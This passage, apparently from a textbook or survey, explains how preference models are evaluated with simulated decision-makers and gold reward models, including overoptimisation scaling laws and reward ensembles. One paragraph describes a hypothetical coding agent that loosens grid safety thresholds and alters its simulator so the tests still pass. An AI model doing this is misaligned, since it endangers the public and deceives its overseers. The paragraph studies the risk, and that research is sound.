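Both algorithms in those studies had a list of objectives, and such a list can be wrong. Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger (2022), in *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction*, call an objective *hidden* if the person cares about it but the program is not optimising it, and *irrelevant* if it makes no difference to the person's U. In one of their examples, a program plans school meals for cost, nutrition and variety, and its designers had merged the repetition of each type of food into a single variety score. Someone reviewing the menus might dislike a menu without being able to say why, perhaps because she cares how often a particular food appears.

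A hidden objective can make a sensible person look irrational. If Mara also wants daylight, she may prefer a bright flat that scores (0.5, 0.5) on rent and commute to a dark one that scores (0.6, 0.6). In a program that models only rent and commute, she has chosen a dominated flat. The error comes from misspecification rather than noise, so asking her more questions about rent and commute would not help.

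Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, tested a way of correcting the list during the search. Their test problems had 4, 10 or 20 possible objectives, and the simulated person initially cared about exactly two. Her U was either a Chebyshev function or a sum of squared weighted shortfalls. The program ran as follows:

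1. It evolved a population of 100 solutions for 200 generations.
2. It showed five solutions to the simulated person, who ranked them by U.
3. A statistical test compared her ranking with the solutions' scores on every possible objective. The program switched on the objectives that predicted the ranking and switched off those that did not.
4. A support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm, fitted Û to her rankings using the objectives that were switched on.
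5. The program evolved the population for another 30 generations, using Û to choose between solutions that did not dominate one another, and then asked again. There were nine rounds of questions and 500 generations in all.

For comparison, the researchers also gave the optimiser the true U, so it had nothing to learn. The results below give the true utility of the best solution found, for all test problems combined. The versions that adjust the objectives use the simpler of the study's two statistical tests, which examines one objective at a time.

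| Version | Before any questions | After 3 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser has the true U | 0.588 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Learns Û, objectives never change | 0.786 | 0.841 | 0.847 | 0.871 |
| Learns Û, swaps objectives | 0.785 | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Learns Û, starts with all objectives and drops some | 0.583 | 0.759 | 0.844 | 0.893 |

The version that kept its original objectives finished 0.020 below the optimiser that had the true U. Correcting the list by swapping objectives reduced the gap to 0.008. Another version started with every objective and dropped enough of them after the first round to avoid more than 60% of the objective calculations. By the fourth round it was typically optimising four objectives, including the two that mattered.

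That version also finished slightly ahead of the optimiser that had the true U, which Shavarani and colleagues attribute to wider exploration. An evolutionary algorithm may not find the maximum of a function even when it has the function, so 0.891 is what this search achieved with perfect knowledge of U, not the best achievable value. The difference between a row of the table and 0.891 is not the regret, because imperfect search causes some regret even when the preference model is perfect.

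The detection step had a weakness that applies to any attempt to learn preferences from rankings. Once the program had fully optimised a relevant objective, all five solutions shown to the person had the same score on it. The objective could no longer explain the ranking, so the program classed it as irrelevant and switched it off. For example, if every flat Mara sees has plenty of daylight, we can't tell from her choices how much daylight matters to her. The researchers added 1% random noise to such scores, which kept the program from treating a satisfied preference as an absent one. The noise improved the results on two families of test problems but made little difference on two others, where the scores were so close to zero that 1% of them was negligible.

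The program could also discover only objectives that someone had already measured. The statistical test had access to the scores for all 4, 10 or 20 possible objectives, including those the program was not optimising. If the landlord's listing had included no information about daylight, no test of this kind could have found that Mara wanted it.

### Preferences that change during the search

The same study simulated *preference drift*, a change in what the person wants while the search is under way. At the third round of questions, the researchers paired an objective that mattered with one that did not and mixed their scores:

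new score 1 = (1 − γ) × score 1 + γ × score 2,

and the same with the two scores exchanged. The drift parameter γ runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete swap. Suppose Mara cares about rent and not about daylight, and a flat scores 0.8 on rent and 0.2 on daylight. At γ = 0.25, the simulated Mara judges the flat as if its rent score were 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. At γ = 1, the figure is 0.2, because daylight has taken over the role of rent. The program receives no warning that anything has changed.

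After a person's preferences change, their older answers reflect the old preferences, but discarding those answers leaves little to learn from. The researchers compared keeping every answer, keeping only the latest round, and a dynamic rule that discards the old answers when the latest ranking points to an objective the program was not optimising. Keeping only the latest round always gave the worst results. The dynamic rule gave the best final solutions at every level of drift, including when γ was 0 and preferences did not change, so its advantage does not come only from tracking changes in preference.

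Drift also makes it unclear what the score should measure. If Mara begins by wanting a cheap flat and ends by wanting a bright one, the same flat can score well on one U and badly on the other. The researcher knows both functions but still has to decide which one counts. The study does not specify whether it scored the final solutions on the preferences before or after the change. Although the later preferences might seem the obvious choice in a simulation, with a real person they are the better reference standard only if she changed her mind because she had learned something, and not because she was tired or the program had steered her.

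### What a score on U leaves out

The drift study involved over four million runs, more than any number of volunteers could have supplied. But a simulated person has only the habits that someone programmed into it. Afsar and colleagues reviewed 48 experiments on interactive methods, from 45 papers, and counted what the experimenters had measured:

| What the experimenters measured | Experiments (of 48) |
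|---|---|
| Whether the method reached the most preferred solution | 18 |
| Whether the person felt convinced by the result | 6 |
| What the person learned about the problem | 2 |
| How much mental effort the method demanded | 1 |
| Whether the method prevented people from stopping too early | 0 |

Early stopping can change which method looks best. In 27 of the experiments the search ended when the person was satisfied, but no experiment simulated that rule with a utility function or an artificial decision-maker. Simulated people usually answered a fixed number of questions or continued until a budget ran out. In practice, people stop after surprisingly few rounds, possibly because they feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which makes it stressful to give up some of one objective to improve another.

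The drift study shows how much this could matter. The version that started with all the objectives and dropped some was the best after nine rounds, but after every earlier round it was behind the version that never changed its objectives. After three rounds, it scored 0.759 and the unchanged version scored 0.841. A person who stopped then and took the best solution found so far would have done better with the unchanged version, which came last after nine rounds.

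Learning about one's own preferences is even harder to simulate. With a fixed U, the simulated person already knows exactly how she would trade rent against commuting, so the simulation cannot measure how well a method helps people work this out. Some later simulations combine a stable core of preferences with a part that changes with the situation, but Afsar and colleagues judge that these do not yet capture all the relevant features of human behaviour.

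Testing with people doesn't automatically solve this. Thirty of the 48 experiments used human decision-makers, but 18 of those had only one, often one of the paper's authors, who made up plausible answers to demonstrate the method. Most of the 12 experiments with several people relied on students or university staff, and only four included experts in the subject. The approach has improved since. Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) tested three methods, each on a separate group of people, so nobody carried over what they had learned from one method to another. They found that *trade-off-free* methods may be better for exploring the whole range of options. These methods start from a solution that is poor on every objective and improve all the objectives together, so the person does not have to give anything up.

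### Decision-makers trained on data

A utility function can easily rank solutions, but some methods require other information, such as which objectives should improve and how far the others may worsen. Yadav and Deb (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, trained neural networks to provide this information. For each test problem, they first generated a wide range of Pareto-optimal solutions and picked a target to represent the person's favourite. They then used a formula to compare every objective of every solution with the target and label it as one to improve, improve up to a limit, leave unchanged, or allow to worsen. They trained one network to predict these labels and another to predict the numerical limits, to which they had added some randomness to imitate human vagueness.

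Yadav and Deb used the networks to compare four established methods (STEM, STOM, GUESS and NIMBUS) on eight problems, with four starting points each. A run succeeded if the network rated every objective of the final solution at least satisfactory. GUESS succeeded in 26 of its 32 runs, STOM in 16, and STEM and NIMBUS in 12 each. All four methods failed in every run on a six-objective problem. Some failed runs stopped too early because the network had rated an objective satisfactory and the method then constrained it so tightly that the others could not improve.

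Yadav and Deb point out that earlier experiments with people had also favoured GUESS. That agreement is encouraging, but it covers only which of four methods came first. The networks were trained on a formula, not on human choices, so the word "trained" can mislead. They therefore add a second source of error to the simulated person. Where a network's answer differs from the formula's, it is wrong according to the target, and nothing suggests that people would make the same mistake.

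### Worst-case regret

All these scores require a known U. Without one, an evaluator can still ask how bad a choice could possibly be. She starts with a set Ω of utility functions that the person might have, and calculates

worst-case regret of x = max over U in Ω of [max U(y) − U(x)],

where y runs over all the available options. A cautious system recommends the option for which this number is smallest, a rule known as *minimax regret*.

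Suppose the flats score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) on rent and commuting, and Mara's U is a weighted average of the two scores, with weight w on rent and 1 − w on commuting. The flats are then worth w, 1 − w and 0.6 to her. Her earlier answers show that w is between 0.3 and 0.6. With utilities of this form, each flat's regret is greatest at one end of that range.

| Flat | Worst weight for it | Its value there | Best value there | Worst-case regret |
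|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The system recommends the compromise flat and can report, without access to Mara's U, that she loses at most 0.1. One more question, whether she prefers (0.6, 0.6) or (0, 1), would reduce the worst-case regret to zero. If she prefers (0.6, 0.6), then w is at least 0.4 and the compromise flat is the best of the three. If she prefers (0, 1), then w is at most 0.4 and (0, 1) is the best.

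Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, designed a method of this kind for high-stakes decisions. They worked with the Los Angeles agency that allocates housing to homeless people. More than 66,000 people in the city were homeless on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. The agency's policy-makers could choose between two allocation policies but found it very hard to describe their preferences in full. A worst-case guarantee is suitable here because nobody can check the agency's true U afterwards.

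The guarantee holds only if the person's true U is in Ω, and one wrong answer can exclude that U. Suppose Mara's weight on rent, w, is really 0.1, the system starts with no information about it, and she accidentally picks (1, 0) over (0, 1). The system infers that w is at least 0.5, recommends (1, 0), and reports a worst-case regret of 0.1. To Mara, this flat is worth 0.1 and (0, 1) is worth 0.9, so her actual regret is 0.8. The reported bound is correct for every U still in Ω, but her wrong answer excluded her true U.

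The set can also leave out her U from the start. If Mara cannot keep her job unless the commute score is at least 0.8, the compromise flat is useless to her, and no weighted average expresses that. Correct answers would only narrow down the weights of a formula that doesn't describe her. The reported regret might even reach zero, because the remaining weights all favour the same flat.

To protect against wrong answers, Vayanos and colleagues allow for limited inconsistency in the responses. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, count how many mistakes the person must have made if a given set of weights were the true one, and keep every set whose count is close to the lowest. Suppose a person answers wrongly 10% of the time, and a wrong set of weights disagrees with the true set on about ten of the questions.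 The wrong set then collects eight more mistakes than the true one on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the method soon discards it. This assumes that her errors are independent. If she consistently underestimates how much she will come to hate a long commute, her answers agree with one another and the wrong set has the lowest count.

A larger Ω makes the guarantee safer but less informative. If w can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret rises from 0.1 to 0.4 for the compromise flat and to 1 for each of the others. Worst-case regret is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the set of preferences over which it was calculated.

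### Simulated teachers and assistants in AI

B-Pref, a benchmark published by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in 2021, uses simulated people to test systems that learn a task, such as making a simulated robot walk, from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. A scripted teacher compares the clips using the task's true reward function, which the learning system cannot see. Researchers can make the teacher choose somewhat at random, flip its answer at a fixed rate, skip a question when both clips are poor, call two similar clips equal, or give most weight to the end of a clip. The benchmark reports how much true reward the trained system earns relative to a system trained directly on that reward. The algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did noticeably worse when the teacher sometimes gave the wrong answer.

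These faults are more varied than a simple error rate, but they include only those a programmer thought of. A scripted teacher also has an exact reward for every clip, so its preference between any two clips is always defined. High scores on B-Pref show that a system can recover a definite preference from faulty answers, but they don't show whether people have preferences that definite.

AssistanceZero, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from a person's actions instead of their answers. It helps the person construct a building in the game Minecraft, in a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person has a building in mind, and the assistant has to infer what it is from the blocks they place and remove. There are more than 10^400 possible buildings, too many to consider one by one, so a neural network predicts the goal and the person's next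 actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. During training, a model of human play takes the person's place. Because the researcher knows the goal, they can measure how much of it the pair completes.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. The experimenters had set the building task, so they knew the goal, but the players' hesitations and mistakes were unscripted. This is a stronger test than one with a simulated player, and scoring is still straightforward because the goal is known. It works because a player can adopt someone else's building as a goal for the length of an experiment, but someone designing her own house may not know what she wants until she sees part of it built.

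## A large reward model standing in for human judges

A programmer can write a formula for what a simulated person wants from a flat or from a robot's way of walking, but nobody can write one for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Researchers who study chatbots therefore take a large reward model fitted to human judgements, freeze it, and treat its scores as the true values during an experiment. This *gold reward model* labels the comparisons used to train a smaller preference model, and it also scores the finished system.

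Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced the method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to study how the quality of a system's replies changes as the system optimises harder against an imperfect reward model. Other researchers had seen quality rise and then fall, but measuring the curve accurately takes very many comparisons, and human judges are expensive.

### The set-up

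The experiment had five steps:

1. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for an earlier project. This was the gold model.
2. A language model wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The reply with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise.
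3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
5. They scored the resulting replies with both the proxy and the gold model.

The gold model serves as U, and each proxy is a Û. Because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, the researchers shifted them to make the starting policy's average 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

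They measured how hard they had optimised a policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum over all replies y of π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Suppose a policy gives each of two replies half the time, and optimisation changes this to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had stayed the same.

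For best-of-n, one can work out the divergence without running the model. Let u be the fraction of ordinary replies that score lower than a given reply. Choosing the best of n draws makes that reply n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen replies gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact when no two replies tie and an upper bound otherwise. The divergence grows slowly with the number of draws, from 0.64 at n = 4 to 5.9 at n = 1,000.

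### The two curves

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy, and the researchers fitted them separately for each method. Roughly, α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

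Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a value of β times that distance, and returns to zero at e times the peak distance.

Take α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. Best-of-n then gives:

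| Draws n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.28 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | −0.10 |

With these coefficients, the gold score peaks at about 25 draws. With 60,000 draws, the chosen reply is worse than one picked at random. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the same coefficients put the peak at d = e², or about 7.4, where the KL divergence is 55 and the gold score is 1.48.

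The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so someone who watched only that score would see no warning. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so their laws predict the gold score but not the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, because a flexible formula can fit almost any curve after the fact. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails for very light optimisation.

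KL divergence is a useful scale for comparing results within one method but not across methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead made the two methods look more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better results. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly, so the policy could be optimized further before the gold score dropped. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict a proxy's peak gold score from its size.

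More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, but training once on four times as many raised it substantially.

A penalty on the KL divergence did not raise the peak gold score in these runs. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early, which can prevent the later fall in the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

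Collecting fresh comparisons during training looks more promising. Suppose a developer divides a distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Four stages would add β · d · log 4 to the score, which is about 2.0 at the peak in the illustration above. This figure is calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and the formula fails when the stages become very short.

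The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods deteriorate in a similar way at high KL divergence, often before the model has seen the full dataset once.

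### Why noise cannot explain the fall

When the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, part of any apparent gain is illusory, an effect called *regressional Goodhart*. The real share of the gain is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which follows from ordinary regression. If the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, the best prediction of the gold score from the proxy score is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy score. Because the noise is independent of the gold score, the covariance is Var(gold) and the variance of the proxy score is Var(gold) + Var(noise).

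That slope can be close to zero but never negative, so noise of this kind cannot by itself make the gold score fall. The measured curves do fall, so something else must contribute to the drop. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for small, bounded noise, but neither version covers the heavy-tailed errors that Majka and El-Mhamdi studied.

Gao and colleagues favour an explanation called *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation produces replies unlike those in the training data, and the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold for them. For example, if longer replies were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer replies, even though a reader would stop benefiting after a page or two. On this explanation, β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, while noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score. The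 experiment did not test this division directly.

### How much another comparison is worth

Gao and colleagues found clean trends for the size of the proxy but not for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a law for the data. Up to constants, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows like

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence.

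Their model contains a large collection of possible replies, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each new prompt makes a random fraction p of the replies relevant. The system has to choose one of them, using what it learned from M comparisons, and its choices may not move more than K from those of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The proof limits the gain in two ways:

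- **Limited movement.** For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, by a standard inequality about KL divergence. The choice t = √(2K)/σ makes this smallest and gives a limit of σ√(2K).
- **Limited data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The system has no information about the rest. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Allowing for prompts where the data are no help, the limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

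The smaller limit applies, and Aouad and colleagues also show that a system can come within a constant factor of it. One way is to pick about √(2M) replies and compare every pair to get a complete ranking of those replies.

Suppose σ = 1 and one reply in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt. The gain then cannot exceed 2.27 with 600 comparisons or 4.17 with 300,000, and doubling the data to 600,000 raises the limit only to 4.33. The law also gives a stopping point for optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons, the amount of data becomes the limit at K = 8.7, or about 16,000 draws in best-of-n, and optimising further cannot raise the maximum gain.

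To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. They fitted straight lines to these peaks, each with a different function of M on the horizontal axis. The table gives the share of variation that each line explained for the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels.

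| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted very slightly better. The law fitted even though the gold scores the researchers examined did not follow a bell curve, so it may not depend much on the assumption that they do.

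Each extra comparison therefore helps less than the one before. If the peak rises linearly with √(log M), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but takes fifty times as many extra comparisons. A developer with a large dataset may do better to use a larger proxy, or to collect comparisons of the optimised policy's current replies.

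The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. It did not measure the effect of adding more comparisons on the same prompts. The bound also levels off, whereas the measured curves in Gao's experiment fall. In the theoretical model, the ideal proxy equals the average gold reward given the data, so optimising it further never does harm on average. Real proxies extrapolate badly, and the theory does not predict how much harm this causes.

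### When the optimiser is very capable

The worst the policies in these experiments could do was write a bad reply. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens when a much more capable system acts in the world to maximise an imperfect objective. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it depends only on outcomes, not on how the system brought them about.

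In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise its score, but they make a catastrophic blackout much more likely than it would be with an incompetent agent, which would have left the grid alone.

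Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ ε).

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, and ε is roughly what a capable agent would achieve by maximising a random objective. D(v ‖ ε) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and ε. For each outcome, there is an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. When p is small, the designer cannot know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank a great many of them correctly.

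With v = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need more than 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in the largest dataset in the study by Aouad and colleagues. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far higher, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes.

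The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences violate this assumption, since someone who wants to avoid a blackout on Monday also wants to avoid one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value, but argue that this helps little because a whole group may be as hard to attain as a single outcome. That seems doubtful for some groups. If "leave the grid as it was" describes a group of acceptable outcomes that is nearly always attainable, p is close to one and the theorem requires only a few bits. The result is a serious warning about objectives fixed in advance, but how much information it requires in practice depends on how well preferences generalise.

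A further theorem is consistent with the rising part of Gao's curves. It shows that, however few bits the designer supplies, optimising some objective by a limited amount does better than a policy that knows nothing about the designer's preferences or the environment. The theorem guarantees only that such an objective exists, so a developer can't use it to determine whether her own objective is suitable or when to stop optimising.

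### Several reward models in place of one

A developer who cannot perfect one proxy can train several and distrust replies that they score differently. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained *ensembles* of five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and scored the results with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The invented scores below show how these rules differ when the penalty is half the variance.

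| Reply | Scores from five proxies | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bad, overrated by one proxy | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks both bad replies above the good one. The two cautious rules reject the reply that only one proxy overrated, but no rule rejects the reply that all five proxies overrated.

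The cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling for up to 12,500 draws. With the main proxy size, ensembles achieved a final gold score about 30% higher than single proxies did when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large to keep the gold score from falling, and that penalty noticeably lowered its final score.

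Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion after training on human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model. Proxies varied more when their random seeds differed from the start of training, before the networks had learned any language, than when the seeds differed only in the last stage. In one summarisation test with best-of-n, the more varied ensembles won 90% of comparisons with the starting policy's summaries, against 87.3% for the less varied ensembles and 85.3% for single proxies. But the ensembles still shared errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the training data. Training on one summarisation objective doubled the length of summaries, and training on another removed numbers from them.

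*Helping or Herding?* gives a plausible reason. Proxies trained on the same comparisons disagree about the close ones, but far outside that data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the general pattern. As an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the average of the reward models. That average equals the gold reward if the models' errors cancel out, but any bias they share remains however many models the developer adds.

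### Errors that the gold model shares

A gold model can have errors in common with the proxies in the same way. Write G for the gold score. The full error of a proxy is then

Û − U = (Û − G) + (G − U).

An experiment with a gold model measures only the difference between the proxy Û and the gold model G. It can't detect differences between G and the person's true utility, because it uses G as the reference standard. If G overrates long replies, it will label them as better, proxies trained on those labels will learn to overrate them too, and the gold score will rise as replies get longer. The gold score curve would then peak later than the person's true utility does, or not at all.

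*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes an example of such an error. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, best-of-n chose the correct answer, "A sponge", and the gold score was 0.48. With 30,000 draws, it chose a wrong answer about a pothole and the gold score was 0.55, so the change counted as an improvement. Averaging over many questions smooths out isolated mistakes like this one but not a consistent bias.

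Gold models also agree with people only moderately well. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) predicted 75.2% of held-out human preferences. Some of the remainder is disagreement between people, which no model could predict, so we can't tell from this figure how much is the model's error. The figure also comes from ordinary replies, while the falling part of the curve concerns unusual ones. The gold model has to extrapolate to those too, and it could give low scores to some that people would like.

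*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same weakness in training, where a system that learns from another model's labels inherits that model's blind spots. An evaluator from a different source can reveal some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and then with a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Most of the results agreed, but the outside model detected more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that a gold model trained on the same data as the proxies scores the policy too highly.

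In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared proxies that reason in writing before choosing the better of two short stories with proxies that answer at once. Their gold model, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the votes of Reddit users on 79% of held-out pairs. According to the gold model, the proxies that answered at once trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive, so this ranking may hold only for that gold model.

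Fewer studies check results against human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people preferred summaries optimised against a reward model to those optimised against ROUGE, an older automatic measure of summary quality. Optimising a learned proxy can therefore satisfy people better than optimising a cruder one. Coste and colleagues cite the same paper for anecdotal evidence that the benefit eventually reverses.

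*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared human judges with a stand-in more directly. The researchers trained systems on 10,000 human comparisons and had people judge the results. As a system optimised its reward model harder, the share of comparisons it won rose and then fell, as in Gao's experiment. The researchers then replaced the people with language models. GPT-4's judgments, using a single prompt, matched those of human judges 65% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%), but led to qualitatively different results for overoptimisation. The researchers reproduced the human pattern by using 13 varied simulated judges and flipping a quarter of the answers at random.

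A stand-in can thus match people's choices about as well as another person would and still give the wrong curve. The comparison with human judges supports the general shape of Gao's curves, but it does not show that scores from a gold model and from a group of people would peak at the same number of draws, which a developer needs to know to choose n.

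## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

An evaluator who knows the true utility function U can compare it mathematically with a preference model Û before anyone trains a system on Û. The more common test is to train a system on Û and score its behaviour on U. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) describes two ways this test can mislead. Training can fail even when Û is accurate, and an inaccurate Û can produce good behaviour by luck. Suppose Mara most wants a robot to wait in room A, then B, then C, but Û ranks the rooms A, C, B. The robot goes to A, so the test does not reveal the error. If someone later locks A, the robot goes to C, the room Mara likes least.

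Comparing Û and U directly requires a distance measure under which a small distance means little regret. In this research both are reward functions, written R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. A policy's value is its average total reward, discounted by a factor γ at each step.

### Why subtraction misleads

Two reward functions can lead to the same decisions and still be far apart by the obvious measure, the average difference between their rewards over all moves. For example, doubling every reward makes this difference large without changing any decision, an objection Skalse and Abate raised to Hong and colleagues.

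Another harmless change, though harder to spot, is to give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The terms of 990 and −1,000 that an observer could not detect in Mara's behaviour were of this kind, with a potential of 1,000 for the room and γ = 0.99. Such terms always cancel as those did, except for −Φ for the starting situation, which does not depend on the policy.

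For a smaller example, suppose the robot can be in the hall or the kitchen, Mara wants it in the kitchen, and γ = 0.5. Reward A gives 1 point for every step that ends in the kitchen, even if the robot was already there. Reward B gives 4 points for entering the kitchen, deducts 4 for leaving it, and gives nothing for staying in either room.

| Move | Reward A | Reward B | A, canonical form | B, canonical form |
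|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Reward B is twice A plus a potential term, with Φ = 4 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. A robot that enters the kitchen and stays there collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 points under A and 4 under B. If it returns to the hall after one step and stays there, it collects 1 under A and 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 under B. Every plan that starts in the hall earns exactly twice as much under B as under A, so the two rewards rank these plans identically. Yet A and B differ by an average of 2 points over the four moves, while A and its negative, under which the robot should avoid the kitchen, differ by an average of only 1 point.

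### EPIC

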